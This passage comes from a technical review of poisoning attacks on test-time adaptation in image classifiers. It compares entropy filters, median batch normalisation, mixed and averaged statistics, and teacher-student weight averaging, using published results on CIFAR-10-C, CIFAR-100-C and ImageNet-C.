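### Dropped inputs can still change the batch statistics

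Filtering an input out of the parameter update does not remove it from the shared batch-norm statistics. In the earlier four-image example, leaving the attacker's image out of the gradient step would not restore the third image's value, because the model has already normalised all four images together.

EATA computes predictions for every input in the batch, then calculates the weights, and then updates the parameters. SAR also computes each prediction and its entropy before filtering. If the network normalises with test-batch statistics, the inputs that either method drops have already influenced the others. The entropies also depend on these shared statistics, so a malicious input could raise the entropy of benign inputs and cause the filter to drop them.

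SoTTA closes the gap by computing its batch-norm statistics only from the images in its memory. An input that fails the confidence test affects neither the statistics nor the parameters. SoTTA also updates the statistics gradually, weighting the new ones 20% and the old ones 80%.

Park and colleagues measured how much this matters. Their white-box attacker tried to change the prediction for one victim input, using 40 malicious inputs in a batch of 200 on the CIFAR datasets and 20 on ImageNet-C. ETA is EATA without its penalty on changes to important parameters. The last row shows a method that averages the statistics over time. It uses the same 80/20 weighting as SoTTA but has no filter.

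| Attack success rate | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-batch statistics only | 83.9% | 91.8% | 97.8% |
| TENT (no filter) | 72.4% | 79.3% | 91.5% |
| ETA | 75.1% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| SAR | 77.4% | 81.6% | 64.5% |
| SoTTA | 21.5% | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Averaged statistics, no filter | 18.2% | 8.7% | 11.0% |

ETA was slightly easier to attack than unfiltered TENT on all three datasets. SAR did better than TENT only on ImageNet-C. SoTTA resisted the attack much better, but its filter doesn't seem to be the main reason, because averaging the statistics without a filter worked about as well.

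### Why malicious inputs often look confident

Filters on entropy assume that harmful inputs have uncertain predictions. But an attacker who optimises an image towards a chosen label normally makes the prediction more certain. The usual loss for this is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability of the chosen label, and it reaches zero only when $q$ reaches 1. As $q$ rises, less probability remains for the other classes, which limits the entropy:

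$$H \le -q \log q - (1-q) \log \frac{1-q}{K-1} .$$

If a prediction gives one class probability $q$, its entropy is highest when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes. With ten classes, even that highest entropy falls below EATA's threshold of 0.92 once $q$ reaches about 0.81, so the prediction is certain to pass. The attacker doesn't have to know about the filter or add an entropy term to the loss.

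Park and colleagues plotted the entropy of malicious and benign inputs on CIFAR-10-C and found that the malicious ones clustered at low entropy, both in attacks on a single victim and in attacks on overall accuracy. When they applied the ETA and SoTTA filters to batches that were 20% malicious, malicious inputs still made up at least 15% of what remained.

A filter that dropped inputs at random would leave the malicious share at 20%. At 15%, malicious inputs passed about 70% as often as benign ones, so even in the best case the filters were only slightly better than chance at telling them apart.

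A filter can increase the malicious share of an update if it rejects benign inputs at a higher rate than malicious ones. EATA used only about half of the heavily corrupted ImageNet images in Niu and colleagues' tests. If a batch of 200 contains 20 malicious inputs, and the filter passes all of them but only half of the 180 benign inputs, the malicious share rises from 10% to about 18%. EATA also gives more weight to inputs with lower entropy, but this does not necessarily give confident malicious inputs more influence, because the entropy gradient shrinks towards zero as a prediction approaches certainty.

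The 2026 trigger attack by Nguyen and Nguyen also produced malicious inputs with lower entropy than benign ones. The researchers say this is because the attack minimises uncertainty to reach the target label. That explanation is incomplete, because the attack's loss rewards the target label on the victims' images, not on the malicious ones. The model's predictions on the malicious images may become confident as a side effect of the strong features needed to shift the batch statistics.

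The trigger attack worked at least as well against methods that filter by entropy as against TENT. Averaged over three datasets and two triggers, its success rate was 85.5% against TENT, 87.1% against EATA and 92.2% against SAR. But these figures can't show how many malicious inputs got past the filters. The malicious and victim inputs shared a batch, so the malicious inputs would have changed the batch's statistics even if the filters had caught them.

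One result is more favourable to filtering. In Nguyen and Nguyen's tests of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C, the wave-pattern trigger succeeded 72.7% of the time against TENT and 47.3% against EATA, while the corner patches succeeded 61.5% and 37.2% of the time. SAR showed no such benefit, and EATA's advantage on CIFAR-100-C was under four percentage points.

### Poisoning with high and low entropy

Su and colleagues put poisoned and benign inputs in separate batches, so their experiments test more clearly whether a filter protects the parameters.

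The high-entropy attack pushes each poisoned image towards a prediction that gives the true class zero probability and divides the rest equally among the wrong classes. With ten classes, the entropy of that prediction is log 9 = 2.20, more than twice EATA's threshold. The attack should therefore do a lot of damage to TENT and little to a method that filters out high-entropy inputs.

The low-entropy attack pushes each image towards a single wrong class so that the image passes the entropy threshold. In earlier trials, such attacks tended to push most images towards the same class, and methods that favour varied predictions, such as EATA, gave those images less weight. Su and colleagues therefore assigned a different wrong class to each true class. This keeps the poisoned predictions balanced, making it an adaptive attack on both of EATA's selection rules.

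The table shows benign error rates for each attack with and without the feature constraint described in the previous section.

| Dataset and method | No attack | High entropy, no constraint | High entropy, constraint | Low entropy, no constraint | Low entropy, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, TENT | 19.7% | 72.8% | 73.9% | 20.2% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10-C, EATA | 18.0% | 21.9% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 45.2% |
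| CIFAR-10-C, SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 24.6% | 19.7% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C, TENT | 60.3% | 81.5% | 92.1% | 38.7% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C, EATA | 32.2% | 32.2% | 37.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C, SAR | 31.6% | 31.7% | 56.1% | 32.0% | 43.3% |

Without the constraint, the high-entropy attack severely damaged TENT but barely affected EATA and SAR. With the constraint, it raised SAR's error on CIFAR-100-C from 31.6% to 56.1%. The constraint probably keeps some poisoned images from becoming uncertain enough for the filter to drop them, but the published results do not include how many passed.

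The low-entropy attack harmed EATA more than the other attack did on both datasets. It raised EATA's error slightly above that of a model with no adaptation (43.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 46.2% on CIFAR-100-C).

EATA and SAR differ from TENT in more than their filters, so Su and colleagues also tested filtering alone by adding an entropy threshold to plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C. The threshold was 0.05 log $K$ (0.115 for ten classes), one-eighth of EATA's.

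| Benign error rate on CIFAR-10-C | High-entropy attack | Low-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Entropy minimisation with a threshold | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| No adaptation | 43.8% | 43.8% |

The threshold cut the error rate by 38 percentage points under the high-entropy attack but by only 8 under the low-entropy attack. Even this strict limit is easy to meet, since any prediction with about 98.5% of its probability on one class always passes. The error rate fell to about 20% under both attacks only when the researchers also used augmented copies of each input and averaged the model's weights over time.

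An operator could lower the threshold further, but this also removes benign inputs that the model needs. Gong and colleagues tested a version of SoTTA with the confidence filter but without class balancing or the sharpness-aware update. With no noisy or malicious inputs, its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 34.9%, compared with 57.7% for the unadapted model.

### Have newer selection rules done better?

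*Adapt in the Wild* (2025), which extends SAR, still selects inputs by entropy. Its stated aim is to remove large, noisy gradients, and it uses entropy as a proxy because filtering directly on the size of each input's gradient is not feasible. It adds a second safeguard by regularising the model's internal features, but the entropy filter accepts the same confident inputs as SAR's.

Lee, Jung and colleagues proposed the DeYO method in 2024, arguing that entropy alone is not enough to guide adaptation. When Nguyen and Nguyen tested it, their trigger attack succeeded 86.3% of the time on average, about as often as against TENT. DeYO did reduce the attack's success on CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-50, from 72.7% to 40.6% for the wave pattern and from 61.5% to 45.5% for the corner patches. As with EATA, there was no such benefit on CIFAR-100-C, where the attack succeeded slightly more often against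 DeYO than against TENT.

Nguyen and Nguyen also cite two 2025 methods, ranked entropy minimisation (Han and colleagues) and a measure of region confidence (Hu and colleagues), but did not test their attack on either. Both methods were proposed to make ordinary adaptation more reliable, so good results on corrupted images would not show that they resist an attacker.

### What a filter can detect

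SoTTA's experiments show where a confidence filter is useful. Gong and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10-C images with an equal number of unwanted inputs, then measured accuracy on the CIFAR-10-C images using the full method and using the method with only the filter removed.

| Unwanted inputs | Accuracy without the confidence filter | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 75.9% | 81.6% |
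| Random pixels | 77.7% | 80.0% |
| Distribution Invading Attack | 84.3% | 84.5% |

The filter helped with digits and random pixels but made almost no difference under attack. The attack was also a poor test, because SoTTA's accuracy was higher with the malicious inputs (84.5%) than without any unwanted inputs (82.2%). The attack used small pixel changes to disrupt other inputs in the same batch, and SoTTA does not normalise with that batch's statistics. Class balancing is no better at exposing such an attack, because Gong and colleagues found that predictions often cluster in a few classes for noisy inputs but not for malicious ones.

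A filter can remove meaningless images and crude high-entropy poison, so it is a reasonable precaution against accidents and unsophisticated attackers. But it cannot reliably detect an image that the model confidently misclassifies. An attacker who has the initial weights can also calculate the entropy of each malicious image on a local copy of the model and submit only images whose entropy is well below the threshold.

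## Can batch normalisation be made hard to manipulate?

Filtering a malicious input out of the parameter update usually doesn't remove its effect on the batch-norm statistics. Going back to the stored training statistics would remove it, but would also lose most of the benefit of adaptation. On CIFAR-10-C, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports an average accuracy over six corruption types of 68.5% with stored statistics and 83.4% with the statistics of a 128-image test batch. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep most of this gain while limiting how far a few images can move the statistics.

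### Mixing in the training statistics

An attacker who arrives after deployment cannot change the statistics stored during training. Wu and colleagues proposed normalising with a mixture of these and the test-batch statistics:

$$\bar{\mu} = \tau\,\mu_{\text{train}} + (1-\tau)\,\mu_{\text{test}}, \qquad \bar{\sigma}^2 = \tau\,\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + (1-\tau)\,\sigma^2_{\text{test}} .$$

At $\tau = 1$ the model uses only training statistics, and at $\tau = 0$ it uses only those of the test batch. One sentence in the published paper reverses these two, but the paper's formula and accuracy results fit the reading given here. Schneider and colleagues had already mixed the two kinds of statistics, but their aim was to reduce noise in small batches.

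Mixing multiplies any shift in the batch mean by $1-\tau$. At $\tau = 0.6$, the value Wu and colleagues recommend, a shift of 1 becomes 0.4. An attacker who can push the batch mean 2.5 times as far can restore the original shift, so mixing makes manipulation harder but sets no upper limit on it.

Wu and colleagues also compared the statistics in all 53 batch-norm layers of a ResNet-50 with and without an attack. The difference was small in most layers but rose sharply in the last few. Their other repair therefore uses training statistics alone in the last layers and the mixture everywhere else.

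On ImageNet-C, attacks using 20 malicious images in a batch of 200 always succeeded against plain test-batch statistics. The two repairs together cut the success rate by about 50 percentage points. With 40 malicious images, they cut it by only about 20 points, even with training statistics in the last 16 layers. On the two CIFAR datasets, attacks using 40 malicious images started with a success rate near 100%. Mixing cut that rate by about 30 points, and the last-layer repair cut it by another 15.

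These repairs reduce accuracy only slightly. The next table gives accuracy without an attack, at medium corruption severity, for a 28-layer Wide ResNet on the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C.

| Weight on training statistics | Last layers using only training statistics | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 86.5% | 68.8% | 52.2% |
| 0.6 | None | 86.5% | 68.7% | 53.3% |
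| 0.6 | 8 | 85.5% | 66.9% | 52.5% |
| 0.6 | 16 | 82.2% | 63.8% | 51.2% |
| 0.8 | None | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.2% |
| 1 | All | 74.9% | 56.4% | 39.8% |

A weight of 0.6 barely reduces accuracy on any of the three datasets, but accuracy falls quickly as the weight approaches 1. The best setting is easy to find on a benchmark with known labels, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the weight and the number of layers is hard without data from the new distribution, which operators normally lack.

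Wu and colleagues also tried changing the initial model. They used adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately misleading images, and expected this to make it less sensitive to disturbed statistics. Against 8 malicious images on ImageNet-C, it lowered the attack success rate by about 80 percentage points. With 32, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Combining adversarial training with a mixing weight of 0.6 reduced the success rate to about 20% for 20 malicious images. However, these models depend heavily on adaptation. With training statistics alone, their accuracy on ImageNet-C was about 31%, compared with 40% for the ordinary model.

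### Averaging the statistics over time

A running average also limits the influence of any one batch. In the version that Park and colleagues tested, the model starts from the training statistics and updates them with each batch $t$:

$$\hat{\mu}_t = \alpha\,\hat{\mu}_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\mu_t, \qquad \hat{\sigma}^2_t = \alpha\,\hat{\sigma}^2_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma^2_t, \qquad \alpha = 0.8 .$$

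This is an exponential moving average (EMA), which gives recent batches more weight than older ones. The current batch always has a weight of 20%. The training statistics have a weight of 80% after the first batch, but only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, after ten. The model can therefore follow a lasting change in the weather, whereas a fixed mixture never adapts to it completely.

A running mean carries over the effect of earlier batches, which also helps a persistent attacker. Suppose every batch contains malicious images that move its mean by 1. The running mean moves by 0.2 after one batch, 0.36 after two and 0.89 after ten. When the attack stops, the error shrinks by a fifth with each new batch, so benign users keep getting distorted predictions for several batches.

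Park and colleagues compared an attack on a single batch with one that continued through the whole stream. When the attacks aimed to raise the benign error rate, the error rate on CIFAR-10-C with the running average was 21.7% after the single-batch attack and 24.1% under the continuous one. (The paper prints an average of 28.8% for the continuous attack, but its results for the 15 corruption types average 24.1%.) On ImageNet-C, the corresponding rates were 73.2% and 75.2%.

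Continuous attacks on single victims did not become more successful on the CIFAR datasets. Each batch had a different victim and target label, so poison from earlier batches did not necessarily help later attacks. An attacker who wanted the same wrong label every time might benefit more than the attackers in these tests did, because the running average retains the effects of earlier batches.

### Replacing the mean with the median

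Park and colleagues' main proposal, median batch normalisation (MedBN), changes how the model computes the statistics of each batch. For every channel $c$, it takes

$$\eta_c = \operatorname{median}(z), \qquad \rho_c^2 = \operatorname{mean}\big((z - \eta_c)^2\big),$$

over all activations $z$ in the channel, across every image and position. It then uses $\eta_c$ and $\rho_c^2$ in place of the ordinary mean and variance. MedBN requires no retraining and fits into any adaptation method that recomputes batch-norm statistics. The idea has a precedent in distributed learning, where a server can combine results from many computers by taking medians, so that a few faulty or hostile machines do limited harm.

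The argument for the median is that a single unbounded value can move the mean by any distance. Raising one of $n$ values by $L$ moves their mean by $L/n$, so an attacker who controls one value can move the mean by $D$ by choosing $L = nD$.

If the attacker controls fewer than half of the values, the median stays between the smallest and largest benign values, however extreme the malicious ones are. This is because more than half of the values are benign. If the median were above every benign value, more than half of all values would lie below it, but at most half can lie below a median. For the same reason, the median cannot be below every benign value.

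The breakdown point is the share of values an attacker must corrupt to push an estimate arbitrarily far. It is one half for the median but effectively zero for the mean, because a single corrupted value is enough to do this to the mean of a batch of any size.

This result limits how far the median can move, but the shift can still be large. If malicious inputs supply 20% of the values, all above the benign ones, the median moves to the 62.5th percentile of the benign values (0.5/0.8 = 0.625). If they supply 40%, it moves to the 83rd percentile.

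The proof also treats the benign values as fixed, which is true only in the first batch-norm layer. Small shifts in that layer change the benign activations in later layers, so the shifts can build up through the network even if every layer uses a median.

MedBN takes a separate median for each channel. Park and colleagues extended their proof to the geometric median, which handles all channels together by finding the point with the smallest total distance to the activation vectors. They considered it impractical because finding that point requires an optimisation, which takes too much computation.

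### One channel, four ways of normalising

An example shows what each repair changes. A batch contains 200 images, with one activation per image in some channel. The 160 benign values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the attacker has set the other 40 to 5. We assume that the training statistics for this channel are also a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and we ignore $\varepsilon$ and the learned scale and shift.

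The ordinary mean is (40 × 5)/200 = 1.0. The average of the squared values is (160 × 1 + 40 × 25)/200 = 5.8, so the variance is 5.8 − 1.0² = 4.8 and the standard deviation is 2.19.

With 60% training statistics, the mean is 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4. The variance is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4.8 = 2.52, which gives a standard deviation of 1.59.

MedBN's centre for this distribution is 0.32, the point below which 62.5% of the benign values lie. Averaging squared deviations from a point other than the mean gives the ordinary variance plus the squared distance between that point and the mean, so MedBN's variance is 4.8 + (1.0 − 0.32)² = 5.26. Its standard deviation is 2.29, slightly larger than the ordinary one.

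The table also includes a running average that meets the attack for the first time.

| Method | Centre | Standard deviation | A benign 0 becomes | A benign 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Test-batch statistics | 1.0 | 2.19 | −0.46 | 0 |
| 60% training statistics | 0.4 | 1.59 | −0.25 | 0.38 |
| Running average, first attacked batch | 0.2 | 1.33 | −0.15 | 0.60 |
| MedBN | 0.32 | 2.29 | −0.14 | 0.30 |

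MedBN keeps a benign value of 0 closest to its correct position, but it does not stop the attack from shrinking the distance between benign values. Without an attack, 0 and 1 are one unit apart after normalisation. Under attack, they are 0.44 apart with MedBN, 0.46 with ordinary statistics, 0.63 with the mixture and 0.75 with the running average.

The mixture and the running average have an advantage here because the example assumes that the training statistics are exactly right for the benign images. Under a real distribution shift, relying partly on the training statistics would itself introduce error.

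### MedBN's variance is still a mean

MedBN's median has a breakdown point of one half, but its variance has a breakdown point of zero. Because the variance is an average of squared deviations, a single extreme activation can make it arbitrarily large.

Suppose the attacker in the example raises the 40 malicious values from 5 to 50. MedBN's centre stays at 0.32, but its standard deviation grows from 2.29 to 22.2. Benign values of 0 and 1 are then normalised to −0.01 and 0.03, which makes the benign images almost indistinguishable in this channel. Real attackers have less freedom, because valid pixel values limit the activations they can produce and they cannot set each channel separately.

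The obvious remedy is to make the spread robust too. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance from the median:

$$\operatorname{MAD}_c = \operatorname{median}\big(|z - \eta_c|\big) .$$

In the example, the MAD is 0.93 whether the malicious values are 5 or 50. Park and colleagues tested this version with test-batch statistics and no parameter updates. The attacker controlled 40 of 200 inputs on the CIFAR datasets and 20 of 200 on ImageNet-C.

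| Measure and method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on one victim, MedBN | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Attack success on one victim, MAD | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Benign error without attack, MedBN | 15.2% | 40.8% | 69.6% |
| Benign error without attack, MAD | 18.4% | 46.1% | 85.1% |
| Benign error under general attack, MedBN | 22.3% | 48.6% | 69.7% |
| Benign error under general attack, MAD | 23.5% | 53.4% | 85.0% |

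The MAD gave much better protection to single victims on CIFAR-10-C, but it also raised the error rate on all three datasets, even under an attack on general accuracy. Its 85.1% error rate on ImageNet-C is slightly above the 82.1% that Su and colleagues measured for a model with no adaptation. At that error rate, an operator would do better to freeze the model, which removes the attack route.

Part of this loss may come from a difference in scale. For normally distributed values, the MAD is only 0.67 times the standard deviation, so dividing by it makes activations about 1.5 times as large as those the later layers were trained on. Statisticians usually multiply the MAD by 1.48 to correct for this, but the formula in Park and colleagues' paper omits this factor. Including it might preserve more accuracy.

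### MedBN's results in its original tests

Park and colleagues gave the attacker the current weights, the whole batch and its true labels, and let it change pixels to any valid value. They used the most severe corruptions. The table shows the attack success rate on one victim with ordinary batch normalisation and then with MedBN, at the same shares of malicious inputs as before.

| Adaptation method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
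|---|---|---|---|
| Test-batch statistics only | 83.9% → 19.2% | 91.8% → 2.8% | 97.8% → 0.4% |
| TENT | 72.4% → 18.4% | 79.3% → 4.2% | 91.5% → 0.4% |
| SoTTA | 21.5% → 7.8% | 7.6% → 2.6% | 15.3% → 0.8% |
| Running average of statistics | 18.2% → 8.7% | 8.7% → 1.6% | 11.0% → 0.3% |
| Mixed statistics | 33.9% → 8.8% | 16.6% → 2.0% | 32.2% → 1.1% |

MedBN lowered the attack success rate in every case, and it worked best when combined with another repair. On CIFAR-10-C, the rate was 18.2% with the running average alone, 19.2% with MedBN alone and 8.7% with both. Park and colleagues report low success for an attack that took the median into account, but Nguyen and Nguyen later reached about 80% success against MedBN with their trigger attack.

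The protection weakens gradually as the attacker's share of the batch grows. The next table covers test-batch statistics without parameter updates. Its first row gives the furthest the attacker could move one channel's median, assuming benign values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Malicious inputs out of 200 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest shift in the median | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
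| Attack success, CIFAR-10-C, ordinary | 21.6% | 42.0% | 84.0% | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| Attack success, CIFAR-10-C, MedBN | 7.1% | 10.3% | 19.2% | 26.8% | 38.3% |
| Attack success, CIFAR-100-C, ordinary | 16.8% | 42.1% | 92.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Attack success, CIFAR-100-C, MedBN | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Benign error, CIFAR-10-C, ordinary | 19.1% | 23.0% | 31.0% | 40.1% | 50.5% |
| Benign error, CIFAR-10-C, MedBN | 16.4% | 18.0% | 22.3% | 28.0% | 34.2% |

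With 80 malicious inputs, the attacker controls 40% of the batch, which is below the median's breakdown point of one half. The attack on a chosen CIFAR-10-C victim still succeeded more than a third of the time. A defence can therefore fail even when the malicious share of the batch is below its breakdown point.

MedBN protects single victims better than overall accuracy. On CIFAR-100-C, 80 malicious inputs produced the chosen label for the victim only 4.3% of the time, but they raised the benign error rate from 40.8% to 61.4%. This fits the weakness in MedBN's variance, because inflating the variance shrinks the differences between all benign images, which can cause many errors without steering any one image towards a particular label.

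Small batches are also harder to protect. Park and colleagues kept the share of malicious images at about 20% and reduced the batch from 200 images to 16. The attack success rate against MedBN rose from 19.2% to 29.1% on CIFAR-10-C and from 2.8% to 12.7% on CIFAR-100-C. Under a general attack on CIFAR-10-C, the error rate on benign images rose from 22.3% to 34.8%. Ordinary batch normalisation did worse at every batch size.

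MedBN also reduced attack success in several other tests. With pixel changes limited to 8/255 of the full range, the attack on CIFAR-10-C succeeded 58.0% of the time against ordinary statistics and 16.1% against MedBN. When the attacker had only the initial weights, attacks on TENT succeeded 53.7% of the time with ordinary statistics and 11.2% with MedBN. MedBN worked on two other network designs as well, a 28-layer Wide ResNet and a ResNeXt-29.

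Park and colleagues also tested semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image, for example as road or pavement. They adapted a model trained on Cityscapes, a set of real street scenes, to the computer-generated scenes of SYNTHIA in batches of three images, one of them malicious. The attacker changed the label of a chosen pixel 69.2% of the time under ordinary batch normalisation and never under MedBN. Without an attack, replacing ordinary normalisation with MedBN lowered mean intersection over union, a standard score for how well predicted regions match the true ones, from 25.4% to 24.2%.

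### The cost without an attack

Park and colleagues describe MedBN's loss of accuracy as negligible. That is fair for CIFAR-10-C, where MedBN added at most about half a percentage point of error across the seven adaptation methods they tested. On CIFAR-100-C it added as much as 2.2 points, and the increase on ImageNet-C was larger.

| Adaptation method on ImageNet-C, no attack | Ordinary | MedBN | Added error (points) |
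|---|---|---|---|
| Test-batch statistics only | 66.6% | 69.6% | 2.9 |
| TENT | 61.1% | 68.4% | 7.3 |
| ETA | 59.1% | 66.2% | 7.1 |
| SAR | 62.1% | 66.7% | 4.5 |
| SoTTA | 60.9% | 64.4% | 3.5 |
| Running average of statistics | 68.4% | 70.2% | 1.8 |
| Mixed statistics | 66.6% | 68.3% | 1.7 |

The paper's main results include only the first of these rows, so they understate how much MedBN weakens TENT. TENT's entropy step reduces the error rate by 5.5 points with ordinary statistics but by only 1.2 points with MedBN, so most of the benefit of updating the parameters disappears.

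A likely cause is that the network learned its weights while batch normalisation used means. If a channel's activations are skewed, their median differs from their mean even when every input is benign, so the later layers receive values with a different centre than in training.

Whether MedBN is worth using depends on how often attacks happen. On ImageNet-C with 20 malicious inputs, a general attack raised TENT's error rate from 61.1% to 72.8% with ordinary statistics, while with MedBN it stayed at about 68% with or without the attack. If the damage lasts for only one batch, MedBN lowers TENT's overall error only when more than about 60% of batches contain such an attack. With test-batch statistics alone, the threshold is about 20%. On CIFAR-10-C it is only 3%, because MedBN adds almost no error there when there is no attack.

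For an operator who fears an attack on one important input, MedBN's protection could justify several points of extra error. In Park and colleagues' tests of TENT on ImageNet-C, MedBN cut the success rate of such attacks from 91.5% to 0.4%.

### Work on the statistics in 2025 and 2026

In *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics*, Kimura (2025) derives the mixing weight that minimises the mean squared error of the adapted statistic under distribution shift. This could help operators who have no labelled data for choosing the weight, but the best weight for ordinary sampling error can differ greatly from the best weight against an attacker.

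A simplified calculation shows why. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between the training and test means, and $v$ the sampling variance of the batch mean. The expected squared error of the mixed mean, and the weight that minimises it, are

$$\tau^2\Delta^2 + (1-\tau)^2 v, \qquad \tau^* = \frac{v}{\Delta^2 + v} .$$

As the batch grows, $v$ shrinks and the best weight on the training statistics falls towards zero. But an attacker who controls a fixed share of the inputs can shift the mean of a large batch as far as that of a small one, so a weight chosen only to reduce sampling error would leave large batches unprotected.

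*Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) applies shrinkage to batch normalisation, moving a group of estimates part of the way towards a common value, which can reduce their total error. The paper reports better results than standard batch normalisation under attack on CIFAR-10 and Cityscapes. However, those attacks alter the images being classified, whereas a poisoned batch harms predictions on unaltered images, so the results do not establish protection against poisoning.

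*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (June 2026) treats MedBN as earlier work and proposes a separate module that operators can wrap around existing adaptation methods. The paper considers malicious inputs that affect both current predictions and later updates.

Repairs to batch normalisation mainly address the first of these effects. The median's guarantee requires a benign majority in each batch, so it does not hold for the entirely malicious batches that Su and colleagues used to corrupt TENT's parameters.

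## Do slower updates, averaged weights or several views of each input help?

Robust batch statistics limit what an attacker can do to inputs in the same batch, but the model still updates its parameters, and a poisoned update affects every later user. Several techniques slow that update or make it rely less on any single prediction. Researchers developed most of them to keep models stable on long streams of benign inputs, so their resistance to attack needs separate evidence.

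### A teacher that changes slowly

CoTTA keeps two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, designed it for conditions that keep changing, such as the weather around a self-driving car. The teacher classifies each input, and the student takes a gradient step towards the teacher's class probabilities. The teacher's weights $\theta'$ then move slightly towards the student's weights $\theta$:

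$$\theta'_{t+1} = \alpha\,\theta'_t + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{t+1} .$$

This is an exponential moving average of weights, usually with $\alpha$ = 0.999. Users receive the teacher's predictions.

If a poisoned batch moves one of the student's weights by 1 and the weight stays there, the teacher's copy will have moved by 0.001 after one batch, about 0.1 after 100 and 0.5 after 693. A short attack therefore barely affects the predictions users see, but the teacher recovers just as slowly after a long attack.

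Weight averaging slows attacks that work by changing the model's parameters, but it doesn't block attacks through batch statistics. The weight-averaged model, or teacher, normally still normalises with the current batch's mean and variance, so a malicious image can distort the prediction for another image in the batch without changing any weight.

A standard benchmark is too short to show what a persistent attacker could do. One pass through CIFAR-10-C is 150,000 images, or 750 batches of 200. After those 750 steps, the original weights still make up 47% of the teacher, but after 20 passes their share is practically zero.

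Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, ran such long streams without an attacker. They trained a student on CoTTA's consistency loss alone, without its other safeguards. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 27.3% over one pass but 7.9% over 20, below the unadapted model's 18.0%. The student learns to copy the teacher's mistakes, and the teacher then absorbs them as the student's weights are averaged into its own. If benign inputs can cause this much damage, averaging alone is unlikely to stop an attacker who can send inputs for months.

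Sójka and colleagues propose freezing the teacher's weights and using the student's predictions. With the same loss, accuracy over 20 passes rose to 31.3%. An attacker cannot change a frozen teacher's weights, but can still distort its batch statistics and mislead the student directly. Freezing also limits useful adaptation. Over 20 passes of ImageNet-C in batches of 64, the accuracy of the full CoTTA method was 52.8% with its usual teacher but 35.4% with a frozen one.

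### Returning weights to their original values

As a second safeguard against drift, CoTTA resets each student weight to its original value with a probability of 1% after each update. After 100 batches, about 63% of the weights have been reset at least once.

Random restoration also limits how far a steady attack can push the student. If every batch moves a weight by $\delta$ and nothing else changes it, the expected displacement $d$ follows

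$$d_{t+1} = 0.99\,(d_t + \delta),$$

which levels off at $99\,\delta$. Without restoration, it would grow for as long as the attack continued. This is a limit on lasting damage, not on the damage from one batch, and it has no effect on the shared statistics.

An operator can also restore the whole model at intervals. RDumb, which does this, had the highest average accuracy (53.3%) of the methods Sójka and colleagues tested on long streams in batches of 64. A full reset removes all earlier poison, but an attacker who is still active can start again immediately.

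### Agreement between augmented copies

An attacker usually tunes a malicious image's pixels precisely, so a slight blur, rotation or colour change can spoil the effect. If the model is confidently wrong on the original but more accurate on altered copies, averaging the predictions gives a better training target. Su and colleagues suggest that these alterations, known as augmentation, protect the update by moving poisoned inputs in a harmless direction.

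CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over 32 randomly altered copies of an image, but only if the original model's confidence in that image is below a threshold. Otherwise, it uses the teacher's ordinary prediction, because Wang, Fink and colleagues found that augmenting high-confidence images sometimes reduced accuracy. This exception is sensible for benign inputs, but an attacker with the original model's weights can check whether its confidence in a malicious image is high enough to skip the averaging.

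Each of CoTTA's three parts improves accuracy when there is no attacker. On CIFAR-10-C, Wang, Fink and colleagues measured an error rate of 20.7% for TENT when it adapted continuously through all the corruptions. Weight averaging reduced this to 18.3%, augmentation to 17.4% and restoration to 16.2%.

Su and colleagues tested the same parts under attack, adding them one at a time to entropy minimisation with a filter that drops high-entropy inputs. The table gives benign error rates on CIFAR-10-C when half the stream is poisoned.

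| Method | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Entropy minimisation with a threshold | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| + augmentation | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| + averaged weights | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| + random restoration | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| Random restoration without the other defences | 29.7% | 50.7% |

Adaptation becomes worthwhile under both attacks only once augmentation is added. Before that, the low-entropy attack left the adapted model slightly worse than one that never adapts. Afterwards, the adapted model made little more than half as many errors as the unadapted one. With averaged weights as well, the error rate was close to the 19.7% that TENT achieves with no attack.

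Su and colleagues call both augmentation and weight averaging very effective, but this experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Weight averaging removed 3.8 points of error under one attack and 0.3 under the other, and the researchers tested it only after augmentation had already removed most of the damage. Restoration added nothing to the full combination. Used without the other defences, it beat the unadapted model under the low-entropy attack but not under the high-entropy one. (The published table leaves entropy minimisation unmarked in that row, but the accompanying text describes every defence as an addition to it.)

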